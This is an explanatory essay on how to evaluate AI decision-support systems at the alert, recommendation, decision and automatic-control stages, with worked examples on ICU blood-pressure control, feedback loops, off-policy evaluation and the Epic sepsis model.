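# Evaluating AI decision support from alerts to automatic control

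## The four stages and what is evaluated at each

AI decision support is software that uses measurements or records to help decide what someone should do. Hospitals use it to spot patients who are getting worse, lenders to judge applicants, and factories to find faulty parts. Some systems only raise an alarm, some recommend an action, some choose the action, and some also operate the equipment that carries it out. The evaluation has to match what the system does. For example, counting false alarms helps a hospital evaluate an alarm, but is much less useful for evaluating a machine that changes a patient's medication automatically.

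Take a patient in intensive care on the night after a major operation. A thin tube in an artery measures her blood pressure continuously, and a pump feeds norepinephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels and so raises the pressure, into a vein. Her pressure starts to fall. A monitoring system could respond to the same readings in four ways:

- It could give an alert, which is a message that a condition is present or likely. The screen shows that her pressure will probably drop below the safe limit within ten minutes, and the nurse works out what to do.
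- It could make a recommendation, which names a particular action for a person to accept, change or reject: raise the norepinephrine from 4 to 6 micrograms a minute.
- It could make the decision, the choice that settles which action will follow. Here the system enters the new dose as an order, and the nurse sets the pump accordingly.
- It could perform the actuation, which means carrying the action out. The software changes the pump's rate itself.

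Every version involves a decision, even if it is a decision to wait. When the system issues an alert or a recommendation, a doctor or nurse makes that decision. A system reaches the decision stage only when its own choice is final.

Placing an order for a patient writes a record in a database. From the IT department's point of view, that is already an action on the world, even though the patient's body has not changed. An evaluator therefore has to name what the action is supposed to change. Otherwise, two people can put the same system at different stages and both be right.

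### Where the division comes from

The idea of splitting automation by function comes from human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate and how far. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, they separated information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. Numbered levels of autonomy are also based on the idea that automation comes in degrees.

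For the patient with falling pressure, acquisition is done by the tube in the artery and the electronics that sample the pressure. Analysis turns the readings into an estimate that the pressure will drop, selection picks the dose, and implementation adjusts the pump.

Action implementation in the 2000 model is the same as actuation here. An alert is mostly information analysis, but it also has to reach a person who is busy with something else. Acquisition is not a separate stage here because every stage depends on it. A blocked arterial line, for example, spoils both the alert and the pump control, so a sound test includes such faults at each stage. Decision selection is split into two stages here, suggestion and automatic choice. In the 2000 model, a system that suggests a dose and a system that picks one automate the same function, the second more fully. Evaluating them is very different,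 however, because only a test of the suggestion has to include a person who may refuse it.

The 2000 model also ranked the criteria for judging automation, placing effects on people (mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill) ahead of the machine's reliability. This order reflects Parasuraman and colleagues' observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, if a nurse checks the monitor less often once an alarm is running, the alarm has changed the care even when it doesn't sound.

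Other papers divide the stages differently, which matters when comparing their figures. For example, *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) uses three levels, from monitoring to limited direct participation. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027), a review accepted for a 2027 volume, charts systems by sensing, inference, decision, actuation and governance. It puts recommendations under decision and alerts under actuation, so many of the systems it lists under actuation send text messages rather than control devices such as infusion pumps.

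Their separate scale for how closely a system ties decisions to actions is more useful here. Of 93 systems for remote monitoring and care at home, 67 (72.0%) analyse, alert or recommend while people keep authority over the care. Another 22 (23.7%) propose, prepare, trigger or carry out an action, and none of these had got past a pilot. Only four of the 93 had reached sustained real-world use, and all four leave authority with people.

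I would not stretch that count too far.

The review covers published systems for homes and remote care, so it cannot show how common automatic control is in intensive care. The group of 22 also includes both systems that need a person's authorisation before they act and systems that do not. Ragusa and colleagues call the pattern descriptive. Still, in home and remote care, nearly everything known about systems that act comes from laboratories and short trials.

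### Measures, and why accuracy runs out

Three measures of accuracy come up constantly in work on alerts:

- Sensitivity is the share of real episodes for which the alert sounds.
- Specificity is the share of uneventful periods in which the alert stays silent.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be right.

The last of these depends on how common the condition is. Writing p for the share of periods in which an episode really follows:

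positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Suppose the blood pressure alert has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and a ward runs it for 1,000 patient-hours, 20 of which lead to dangerously low pressure (the numbers are invented). The alert catches 18 of the 20 but also sounds in 98 of the 980 uneventful hours, so 18 of its 116 alerts, or about 16%, are correct. Nurses on this ward have good reason to stop rushing to the bedside when it sounds. On a ward with sicker patients, where 200 hours in 1,000 lead to low pressure, the same software gives 180 correct alerts and 80 false ones, so about 69% are correct.

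Such figures also don't measure whether the alert helps anyone. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that evaluators should treat a medical AI system as part of a path from test to decision, in which the output reaches a particular user, who makes a particular decision, which leads to an action and then to a measurable outcome. High accuracy on old records does not establish that the path works. Their article is a narrative review that relies on argument and selected studies, but the point is hard to dispute for the patient with falling pressure, because a correct alert changes nothing if the nurse already knew.

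Accuracy becomes harder to define once the system recommends treatment. Two competent doctors may reasonably choose different doses, or one may give fluid where the other gives more norepinephrine. The doctor's response also matters as much as the suggestion. For example, a system might suggest a suitable dose in 90 of 100 cases, and doctors might accept 81 of those suggestions and reject 5 of the 10 bad ones. If every rejected good suggestion leads to a poor dose and every rejected bad one leads to a suitable dose, 86 patients receive a suitable dose, four fewer than with the software alone. More discerning doctors would do better than the software alone, so its 90% accuracy isn't enough to predict whether doctors will improve on its suggestions or make the results worse.

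When the system decides, the doctor can no longer refuse its advice, so its rare errors go straight into orders. Evaluators then need to know how often it hands cases back to people and whether those are the right cases. Actuation adds a closed loop, in which the system's actions change the measurements that determine its next actions. The pump raises the dose, the patient's blood pressure rises, and the system uses the new pressure to make the next adjustment. A small delay or a faulty sensor can make the system keep reacting to its own corrections.

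| Stage | Object evaluated | Comparison needed | Main measures | Typical failure | Who can still stop the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | The signal and the staff's response to it | Signal against an independent record of episodes; care with the alert against care without it | Sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value, alerts per shift, time from alert to a named event | A missed episode, or so many false alarms that staff stop responding | The nurse or doctor who checks the patient |
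| Recommendation | The suggested action together with the person's answer | Clinicians with the suggestion against clinicians without it | Quality of the final choice, acceptance of good and bad suggestions, time taken | A person accepts a bad dose or rejects a good one | The prescriber, before signing |
| Decision | The system's choices across all cases, including those it hands back | Outcomes under the system's choices against outcomes under present practice, in similar patients | Patient outcomes, harmful orders, cases handed back, reversals by staff | The same mistake in every similar case | The pharmacist or nurse who sees the order before giving the drug |
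| Actuation | The whole loop of sensor, software, pump and patient | Automatic control against manual control, in normal running and under faults | Time in the target range, overshoot, delivered dose against commanded dose, time to a safe state after a fault | A false reading drives a real change in dose | A safety limit in the pump, or a nurse who notices in time |

The last column of the table may look more reassuring than it should, because a person can stop an error only if she sees it, has time to act (the intervention window may be short) and still knows how. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, a position paper on manufacturing, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) warn that people may lose the skill to step in when a process runs by itself. They suggest that systems should sometimes hand even fully automatable tasks back to people so that they keep the skill. The paper reports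 no experiment on this, so it gives no estimate of how fast people lose the skill or how much practice they would need to keep it. Still, the risk means that someone has to test whether nurses can take over from the automatic pump, preferably with nurses who have worked alongside it for some months.

### Five events that share one name

"The system increased the dose" can refer to at least five different events. In the running example they might go like this:

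1. Proposal, 02:10:00. The software suggests raising the norepinephrine from 4 to 6 micrograms a minute.
2. Approval, 02:10:40. The nurse accepts.
3. Command, 02:10:41. The software sends the new rate to the pump.
4. Execution, 02:10:45. The pump runs at the new rate.
5. Effect, some minutes later. The patient's pressure rises.

Any of these steps can fail. The nurse may approve a suggestion that has expired, so no command goes out. The pump may receive the command but stay at the old rate because someone has locked its controls. It may run faster while the drug leaks from a displaced line. The drug may reach the bloodstream but not raise the pressure enough, because the patient is bleeding and needs something else. The patient's pressure can also recover because a doctor gave fluid, even though the pump never changed.

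Medical records can also describe the same events inaccurately. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) points out that late charting, coding mistakes or a gap between order and delivery can make the documented drug differ from the one the patient received.

When the system runs by itself, nobody approves each change, but someone has approved a whole class of changes in advance by choosing the target pressure and the highest dose the pump may give. An evaluator who asks only whether a human approved will miss the difference between this and approval of each change. A nurse who reviews one proposed change at the bedside knows things that a committee setting limits six months earlier could not have known.

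Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, make similar distinctions for software agents. They separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and propose an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effect, with a record for each handoff between agents. They describe the terms as their own working vocabulary, and the five events used here are not based on a standard either. The division is useful in practice because each event requires different evidence. The software can log its own proposal, the nurse's login can identify who approved it, and the pump's flow sensor can confirm that the rate changed. Only a measurement on the patient can show an effect, and even then a comparison is needed to rule out other causes.

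### The same output as advice and as a decision

A system's stage depends on what people do with its output as well as on the product itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this issue in a dispute over credit scores.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

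A score is designed to work much like an alert, giving an estimate of risk to someone else, who makes the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

The Court read "decision" in the first condition broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. On the second, all sides agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was a form of automated profiling. For the third, the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 when the score plays such a "determining role".

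The judges also considered the narrower reading, in which the score only prepares a decision that the bank then takes. They rejected it because it would leave a gap in applicants' legal protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, because it would not have made the decision, and the bank generally lacks the information to explain it.

The ruling is a limited guide to evaluation because it interprets one legal term, relies on the German court for the fact that refusals were nearly automatic, and names no percentage at which advice becomes a decision. It also did not end OQ's dispute. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring. But the ruling's reasoning carries over to hospitals. If doctors sign every suggested dose within two seconds, a product sold as advice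 is making the decisions, and evidence from doctors who weighed suggestions carefully no longer applies to it.

A high acceptance rate does not by itself prove that a system meant to make recommendations is in practice automatic. Doctors may accept 98% of suggestions because 98% are good. An evaluator needs enough bad suggestions to see whether anyone objects to them. Conversely, if a pharmacist carefully reviews every order that a system places, and often changes it, the system is in practice making recommendations, even if its vendor calls it automatic.

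Marx and colleagues divide an action into a trigger, a decision and an execution, with optional checks after the decision and after the execution. In their example from a car factory, a part arrives, the system examines its paint for defects, and the line either sorts the part out or passes it on. In the 2000 model, finding a scratch is information analysis. Marx and colleagues count it as the decision because it determines whether the line removes the part. If an inspector looked at each flagged part instead, the same camera would be giving alerts.

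### Several stages in one product

One product can also fit several rows of the table. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, sketch an agent for patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose effect doctors track with a regular blood test. The agent would send an immediate notice for a critical result and schedule a review for a borderline one. It would also look for causes, such as missed doses or a new medicine, and need human consent before any dose change. They offer the agent as an illustration and report no trial of it.

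As described, the agent does several jobs. It alerts staff to dangerous results. If it books the reviews itself, it also decides and acts, but only on the clinic's diary. It can only recommend a dose. Dinc and Ardic call the distinction between recommendation and execution critical, and it applies within their own example. A single accuracy figure for the agent would average over jobs whose errors range from a needless appointment, which wastes an hour, to a wrong warfarin dose, which can cause a bleed.

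The stage can also change from minute to minute. Suppose that the norepinephrine controller adjusts the pump automatically between 2 and 8 micrograms a minute, needs the nurse's approval to go higher, and only sounds an alarm when the arterial signal is noisy. Even if each mode passes its own tests, a switch between them can harm the patient if the nurse believes that the software is still adjusting the dose when it has gone back to sounding an alarm. Marx and colleagues recommend a similar step back for the paint inspection, where the system should request human input when it encounters an unfamiliar part. Someone still has to be there and know that they are now responsible for responding.

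This also complicates the published counts. Ragusa and colleagues coded every system by the highest level it had demonstrated, which is a fair way to map what systems can do but doesn't show how long they operate at each level. A controller that acts alone for ten minutes a night and only sounds alarms for the rest of the night would be in their top category. A hospital evaluating it would need a record of which mode was running when each dose changed.

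## Formal analysis: what evidence from one stage says about the next

A hospital that has tested an alert and likes the results may want to let the software treat patients directly. The test results will still be correct when it makes the change, since the software and the patients are the same, but simple arithmetic shows why they don't establish whether the patients will do better.

### One alert, two ways of acting on it

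In this example, whose numbers are all invented, 20 of 1,000 patients will have a dangerous drop in blood pressure if nobody treats them. An alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% sounds for 16 of these 20 and for 98 of the other 980. Timely treatment prevents the drop in 25% of the patients who would otherwise have it, and late treatment prevents none. The treatment's side effects can harm anyone who receives it.

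If the alert goes to staff, they look at each patient before acting. They treat 12 of the true cases and 20 of the false ones, and half of these treatments start in time. An automatic system treats all 114 patients immediately.

| | Staff respond to the alert | Software treats every alerted patient |
|---|---|---|
| True cases treated in time | 6 | 16 |
| Drops prevented | 1.5 | 4 |
| Patients treated | 32 | 114 |
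| Net benefit if treatment harms 2% | 1.5 − 0.64 = 0.86 | 4 − 2.28 = 1.72 |
| Net benefit if treatment harms 5% | 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 | 4 − 5.7 = −1.7 |

Net benefit is the number of drops prevented minus the number of patients harmed, with a drop and a harmed patient counted as equally bad. At a 2% rate of side effects, automation has about twice the net benefit of the staff. At 5%, both arrangements do more harm than good, and automation is much worse. The alert's accuracy is the same at both rates, so the hospital would not know which arrangement to choose even if it doubled the size of its accuracy study.

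Let h be the share of treated patients who suffer harm. The net benefit is 4 − 114h when the software acts on its own and 1.5 − 32h when staff handle the alert. The two are equal when h is about 3.05%. When h is between roughly 3.5% and 4.7%, the alert does some good if staff handle it but net harm if the software acts on it alone.

Automation wins at 2% because the staff are slow, though they are fairly good at telling true alerts from false ones. If they treated the same 32 patients in time, they would prevent 3 drops and harm 0.64 patients, for a net benefit of 2.36, which is higher than the automatic system's. A hospital in this position might gain more by keeping the drug closer to the bedside than by buying a controller.

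The calculation gives every true case the same 25% chance of benefit, which favours the accuracy figures. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, note that the number of true positives is only an upper limit on how many events an alert can prevent. They describe two models that each catch 100 of 200 high-risk patients. The patients caught by the first model are too ill to respond to treatment, while those caught by the second would respond. Both models have a sensitivity of 50%, but only the second is of much use. Comparing models by sensitivity works if treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, which a study of the alert alone cannot establish.

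### How a useful alert spoils its own test data

Suppose the hospital adopts automatic treatment and tests the alert on another 1,000 patients just like the first. Treatment prevents 4 of the 16 drops that the alert caught, so the records show 12 alerts followed by a drop and 102 followed by no drop. Positive predictive value falls from 14.0% to 10.5%. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 75%, because 16 drops still happen and the alert sounded for 12 of them. If the treatment always worked, only the 4 missed drops would remain, and the alert would appear to have a sensitivity of zero.

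*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the pressure holds, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. More effective treatment makes the model look less accurate, so staff may stop trusting a system that is helping their patients. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations, because if they follow them often, apparent inaccuracy may be a sign of success.

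Judging the alert only on untreated patients avoids outcomes altered by treatment, but it can underestimate how often the alert is right. In the arrangement with staff, 82 alerted patients go untreated and 4 of them have a drop, so the alert appears to be right 4.9% of the time. The real figure is 14.0%, nearly three times as high. The staff are good at picking out the patients who need treatment, so the alerts for the remaining patients are mostly false alarms.

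*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions, either of which is sufficient for this remedy to be safe. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat does not depend on anything else related to what would happen without treatment. The staff in the example break this condition by using their own judgement. The second is that the bias stays constant over time. If the gap between 14.0% and 4.9% never changes, a fall in the lower figure still shows that the alert has got worse, even though the figure itself is wrong.

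The gap may not stay constant while people are getting used to a new system. Feng and colleagues cite TREWS, a sepsis warning system whose users' likelihood of interacting with an alert depended on their earlier experience with it. Once the software treats all 114 alerted patients, the hospital can no longer check the alert this way, because no alerted patient is left untreated. Errors also start to matter more at that point.

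#### When harm makes a model look better

The distortion can also run in the other direction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical centre wants to treat fewer people, so it reserves the therapy for those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it would help most.

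In an invented example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survived six months. When the fast group no longer receives it, only 20 of that group survive. The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so an evaluator who looks only at the AUC would report an improvement even though 20 more people have died.

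van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration, which means that predicted risks match observed frequencies: of the patients given a 30% risk, 30% have the event. If a model is well calibrated before a hospital starts using it and stays so afterwards, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment made no difference. For a model whose purpose is to change treatment, perfect calibration in use is therefore bad news.

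Their proofs cover a deliberately simple case, with one yes-or-no feature, one yes-or-no treatment and a previous practice of treating either everyone or no one. The exact conditions will differ on real wards, which are more complicated, but the simple case is enough to refute the general claim that good accuracy after deployment means the deployment went well.

Retraining on the new records can make predictions worse. In a hypothetical case from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model gives certain transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves an artificial lung for patients above 10%. The excluded patients die, the hospital retrains the model on their deaths, and the new version gives similar patients a zero chance. Several models in one hospital can also interfere with each other. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over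 time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports a simulation with intensive care data in which models that predict kidney injury and death could impair their own performance and that of other models. One of the researchers, quoted in *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* from their institution, Mount Sinai, recommends that health systems track which patients a prediction has affected. Without that record, a later evaluator cannot separate those patients from the rest.

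### Estimating a new rule from records of an old one

A hospital considering a new dosing rule may already hold thousands of records of doses that nurses chose. Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. The method is attractive because the records already exist and a randomised trial can be expensive, slow or ethically difficult, as Taufiq (2024) notes in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*.

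The basic method is importance weighting. Each old case counts for more if the new rule would choose the recorded action more often than the old rule did, and for less if it would choose it less often:

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ [new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / old(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here n is the number of cases, xᵢ is what the decision-maker knew about case i, aᵢ is the action taken and rᵢ is the result. new(aᵢ | xᵢ) and old(aᵢ | xᵢ) are the probabilities of taking that action in that situation under the new and old rules.

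In an example with two actions, there are 100 records of patients with falling blood pressure. The nurses raised the norepinephrine by 2 micrograms a minute in 20 cases, and 15 of those patients recovered. They waited in the other 80, and 40 recovered. The overall recovery rate was 55%. We assume for now that the choice did not depend on how ill the patient was.

The new rule would raise the dose 80% of the time. Each case with a raised dose gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each case of waiting gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The estimated recovery rate is (15 × 4 + 40 × 0.25)/100, or 70%. The hospital can make this estimate before treating any patients under the new rule.

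The estimate depends heavily on the 20 patients whose dose went up. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 31, so the 100 cases carry roughly as much information as 31 equally weighted ones.

Sequences of decisions are much harder to evaluate because the ratios multiply. Ten increases in a row would give one patient a weight of 4¹⁰, or about a million, and ten periods of waiting would give another a weight of about one millionth. A single unusual recovery could then swing the result. The same problem occurs with real records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1.0 out of 500 patients for one learned policy, and Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*,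 reports one of 0.21% of 44,894 stroke patients.

#### Actions that nobody tried

The formula also requires overlap, meaning that any action the new rule might take in a given situation must have had some chance of being taken there under the old rule. Otherwise the ratio's denominator is zero, and there are no cases to weight.

Suppose the new rule would raise the dose by 3 micrograms in a random 30% of cases and by 2 micrograms in the rest. The 2-microgram increase contributes 0.7 × 75%, or 52.5 percentage points, to the recovery rate. No nurse ever raised the dose by 3 micrograms, so that increase could contribute anything from 0 to 30 points. The new rule's recovery rate therefore lies between 52.5% and 82.5%, and we cannot tell from the records whether it is higher than the present 55%.

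Further assumptions can narrow that range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) calculates limits on the missing part by assuming that outcomes change smoothly between similar situations. If one extra microgram could shift the recovery rate by at most 10 percentage points, the larger increase would lead to recovery in 65% to 85% of cases, and the whole rule would lead to recovery in 72% to 78%. The rule now looks clearly better than present practice, but this depends entirely on the 10-point limit. Nobody has measured that limit, and responses can change abruptly with dose.

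Another option is to evaluate a different rule that uses only dose changes the nurses made. *DOLCE* (2025), a paper on off-policy methods, rightly notes that this substitution can be desirable but no longer evaluates the original rule. A rule that always raises the dose by 2 has an estimated recovery rate of 75%, but the hospital cannot use that estimate to judge a rule that raises it by 3.

Two rules can sometimes be compared even when neither can be evaluated on its own. Suppose two new rules both raise the dose by 3 in the same 30% of cases. In the remaining 70%, the first raises it by 2 and the second waits. The effect of the untried increase of 3 is the same for both rules and cancels out, so the first rule is better by 0.7 × (75% − 50%), or 17.5 points. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) uses this cancellation for software agents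 that choose between tools such as reading a file or closing a support ticket. It worked in all five runs that had gaps in the records, but cautious bounds on sampling error did not show that the new choices were an improvement. The working paper has not been peer reviewed.

Li also distinguishes permission from overlap. If an agent is allowed to use a tool but has never used it, the log contains no results from that tool. This is a problem for staged autonomy because the next stage often allows actions that the system could not take before.

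Many evaluators fill gaps in the records with a model that predicts the result of each action. A doubly robust estimator combines such a model with importance weights and uses the recorded results to correct the model's errors. In one of Li's simulated settings, the plain model had a mean error of 0.0139, against 0.0272 for the doubly robust estimator. When conditions shifted, the plain model's error rose to 0.0948, while the doubly robust estimator's was 0.0227. Neither method can correct a prediction about an action with no recorded results.

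#### Reasons that nobody recorded

So far the nurses' choices have had nothing to do with how ill the patients were, which is hardly realistic. Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit (2024), in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators*, give a two-action example that translates easily to a hospital. A third of patients are sicker than the rest in a way that the doctors can see but the records omit. A strong treatment works better than a mild one for everybody:

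| | Share of patients | Recover with strong treatment | Recover with mild treatment | What doctors give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker | 1/3 | 25% | 17% | Strong |
| Less sick | 2/3 | 50% | 33% | Mild |

Giving everyone the strong treatment would lead to recovery in 42% of patients, against 28% if everyone got the mild one. The records show the opposite ranking, with recovery in 25% of patients who got the strong treatment and 33% of those who got the mild one. More records would make these last two estimates more precise but would not correct the ranking.

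Both treatments appear in the records, so a check for overlap would pass. If the records included severity, the check would fail, because none of the less sick patients received the strong treatment. Even complete records from these doctors could not establish how the strong treatment would affect those patients.

Condensing the data can cause a similar loss. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study records that merge situations that were distinct when someone made the decision. They prove that such records can support an evaluation only if all the merged situations would have the same weights. For example, a database that keeps only the average blood pressure for each hour merges patients whose pressure was steady with patients whose pressure was falling. If nurses treated the two groups alike but the new rule would raise the dose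 only for the second, the weights differ, and collecting more hourly averages will not help.

Moving from advice to automatic treatment may also change the action itself. In the 1,000-patient example, staff treated 12 true cases and prevented 1.5 drops, a success rate of 12.5%, because half the treatments came late. The records label both prompt and late treatment as "treat", but automatic treatment would resemble only the prompt kind. An off-policy estimate from otherwise perfect records would therefore apply the 12.5% rate to all 16 true cases and predict 2 prevented drops under automation instead of 4. With a 2% rate of side effects, it would predict a net loss of about 0.3, while the real result would be a gain of 1.7. Errors also arise when a log lists an action that never took place, because the formula then attributes the result to the wrong action.

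### Why closed loops need dynamic tests

When the software runs the pump, each dose changes the blood pressure that it will read next. Let x(t) be the number of points (millimetres of mercury) by which the patient's pressure is below target at step t. A simple controller corrects in proportion to the shortfall, with a strength, or gain, of k:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t)

With k = 1.5 the controller overcorrects, but each error is half the size of the last and the pressure settles. Now let the reading arrive one step late:

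x(t+1) = x(t) − k x(t−1)

Starting from a shortfall that has stood at 8 for two readings, the pressure behaves like this (negative numbers mean that it is above target):

| Step | k = 1.5, no delay | k = 1.5, one step late | k = 0.5, one step late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | −16 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −10 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 14 | −2 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 29 | −1 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 8 | 0 |
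| 7 | −0.06 | −35.5 | 0.5 |

With the delay, the controller keeps treating a shortfall that no longer exists. At step 2 the pressure is 16 points too high because the software has just responded to the old reading, which was 8 points too low.

Substituting x(t) = zᵗ into the delayed equation gives z² − z + k = 0, which determines the limit on k. The two roots multiply to k, and for k above 1/4 they are a complex pair of equal size, so each has size √k. A gain of 1.5 therefore makes the swings grow by a factor of about 1.22 at every step. Errors die away only if k is between 0 and 1. At k = 1 exactly, the pressure cycles forever, although without the delay the same gain would remove the whole error in one step. If the reading is two steps late, the upper limit falls to about 0.62, so a controller with a gain of 0.9 would pass a test with one step of delay but fail on a ward with two.

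Replaying stored readings would miss all of this. An evaluator could feed the software 10,000 old blood pressures and check that it always outputs the correction its designers intended. The software would pass with or without the delay, because the next pressure in the file followed a dose that a nurse gave years ago. Schuler and colleagues find the same problem in alerts that run every hour. Once the first alert prompts an intervention, the rest of the stored record no longer represents what would happen in use.

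A successful trial of the software as an adviser might also miss the problem. A nurse who has just raised the dose will probably wait for the increase to take effect before accepting another, and this wait stabilises the loop. If the hospital removes the approval step to save time, it also removes the wait.

A dynamic test lets the commands change the readings, usually with a simulated patient at first. Linial and colleagues warn that small errors in how a simulator moves from one state to the next can add up to completely wrong predictions over a long run. Taufiq offers a partial check on simulated patients, using bounds calculated from real records. The bounds remain valid even when doctors acted on unrecorded information. A simulator that falls outside them is wrong, but staying inside them doesn't prove it accurate.

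### What only field data can supply

The 1,000-patient calculation treats the rate of harm from treatment as known, and the choice between staff and software depends on whether that rate is above or below about 3%. Small trials can't measure the rate precisely enough to settle this. If 2 of 100 treated patients suffer harm, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 7%, which includes the best and worst cases in both columns. If 20 of 1,000 do, the interval is about 1.2% to 3.1%, which still just reaches the break-even point.

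The calculation also leaves out changes in staff behaviour and competition between patients for resources. On a real ward, the alert changes how closely nurses watch their patients, and treating 114 patients instead of 32 uses drugs, pumps and attention that others need. Only observing the ward can show how large these effects are, and behaviour observed before the change may be a poor guide to behaviour after it.

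In off-policy evaluation, an evaluator cannot tell from the records alone whether they contain every reason for the doctors' choices. Randomizing some of those choices avoids this problem. If doctors consider two doses equally reasonable, the hospital can choose between them at random and record the odds. This gives the evaluator known probabilities and guarantees overlap for those two doses. Li's simulated agents did the equivalent by trying a random permitted action in a fixed share of cases. Nobody could ethically do this with a dose that doctors believe is dangerous, so the method helps least with the actions furthest from present practice.

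The feedback equations assume that the patient responds the same way at every step and that nothing else disturbs the pressure. But patients bleed, wake up and differ in their sensitivity to norepinephrine. The delay in the loop must be measured on the real equipment. A pump's maximum dose would stop the swings from growing without limit, but a patient whose pressure keeps swinging between the two ends of the permitted range is still in danger.

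To test whether patients do better overall, van Amsterdam and colleagues favour cluster-randomised trials, which randomly assign caregivers to have access to the model or not. Comparing outcomes between the groups measures the combined effect of the treatment, the delays and the staff's reactions, so researchers don't have to estimate each one separately. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that randomised trials are the best test but warn that they can take several years, by which time patients and care may have changed enough to make the model out of date.

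## Stored records, silent trials and before-and-after studies

Randomised trials can take years, so hospitals usually have to judge a system on other evidence. Researchers can compare its output with stored records. They can also run a silent trial, in which the software works on live data but the clinicians treating the patients never see its output. Once staff are using the system, researchers can compare patients treated before the hospital introduced it with those treated afterwards, or patients whose doctors responded to it with those whose doctors did not.

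### An alert tested on stored records

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

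An AUC summarises all possible alert thresholds, but a hospital has to choose one. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of patients and missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model caught roughly 840 cases, but in about 660 of them doctors gave antibiotics in time anyway. The alert might have made a difference for the other 183 patients, or 7% of those with sepsis.

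Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Billing codes might be good enough for counting cases over a year, but an alert has to come before a particular moment, which the codes don't give.

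A later study of the same model in nine hospitals found that it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* quotes the researchers' suggestion that such models may be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill. But a lower rate of sepsis in those hospitals would normally mean that more of the alerts are false.

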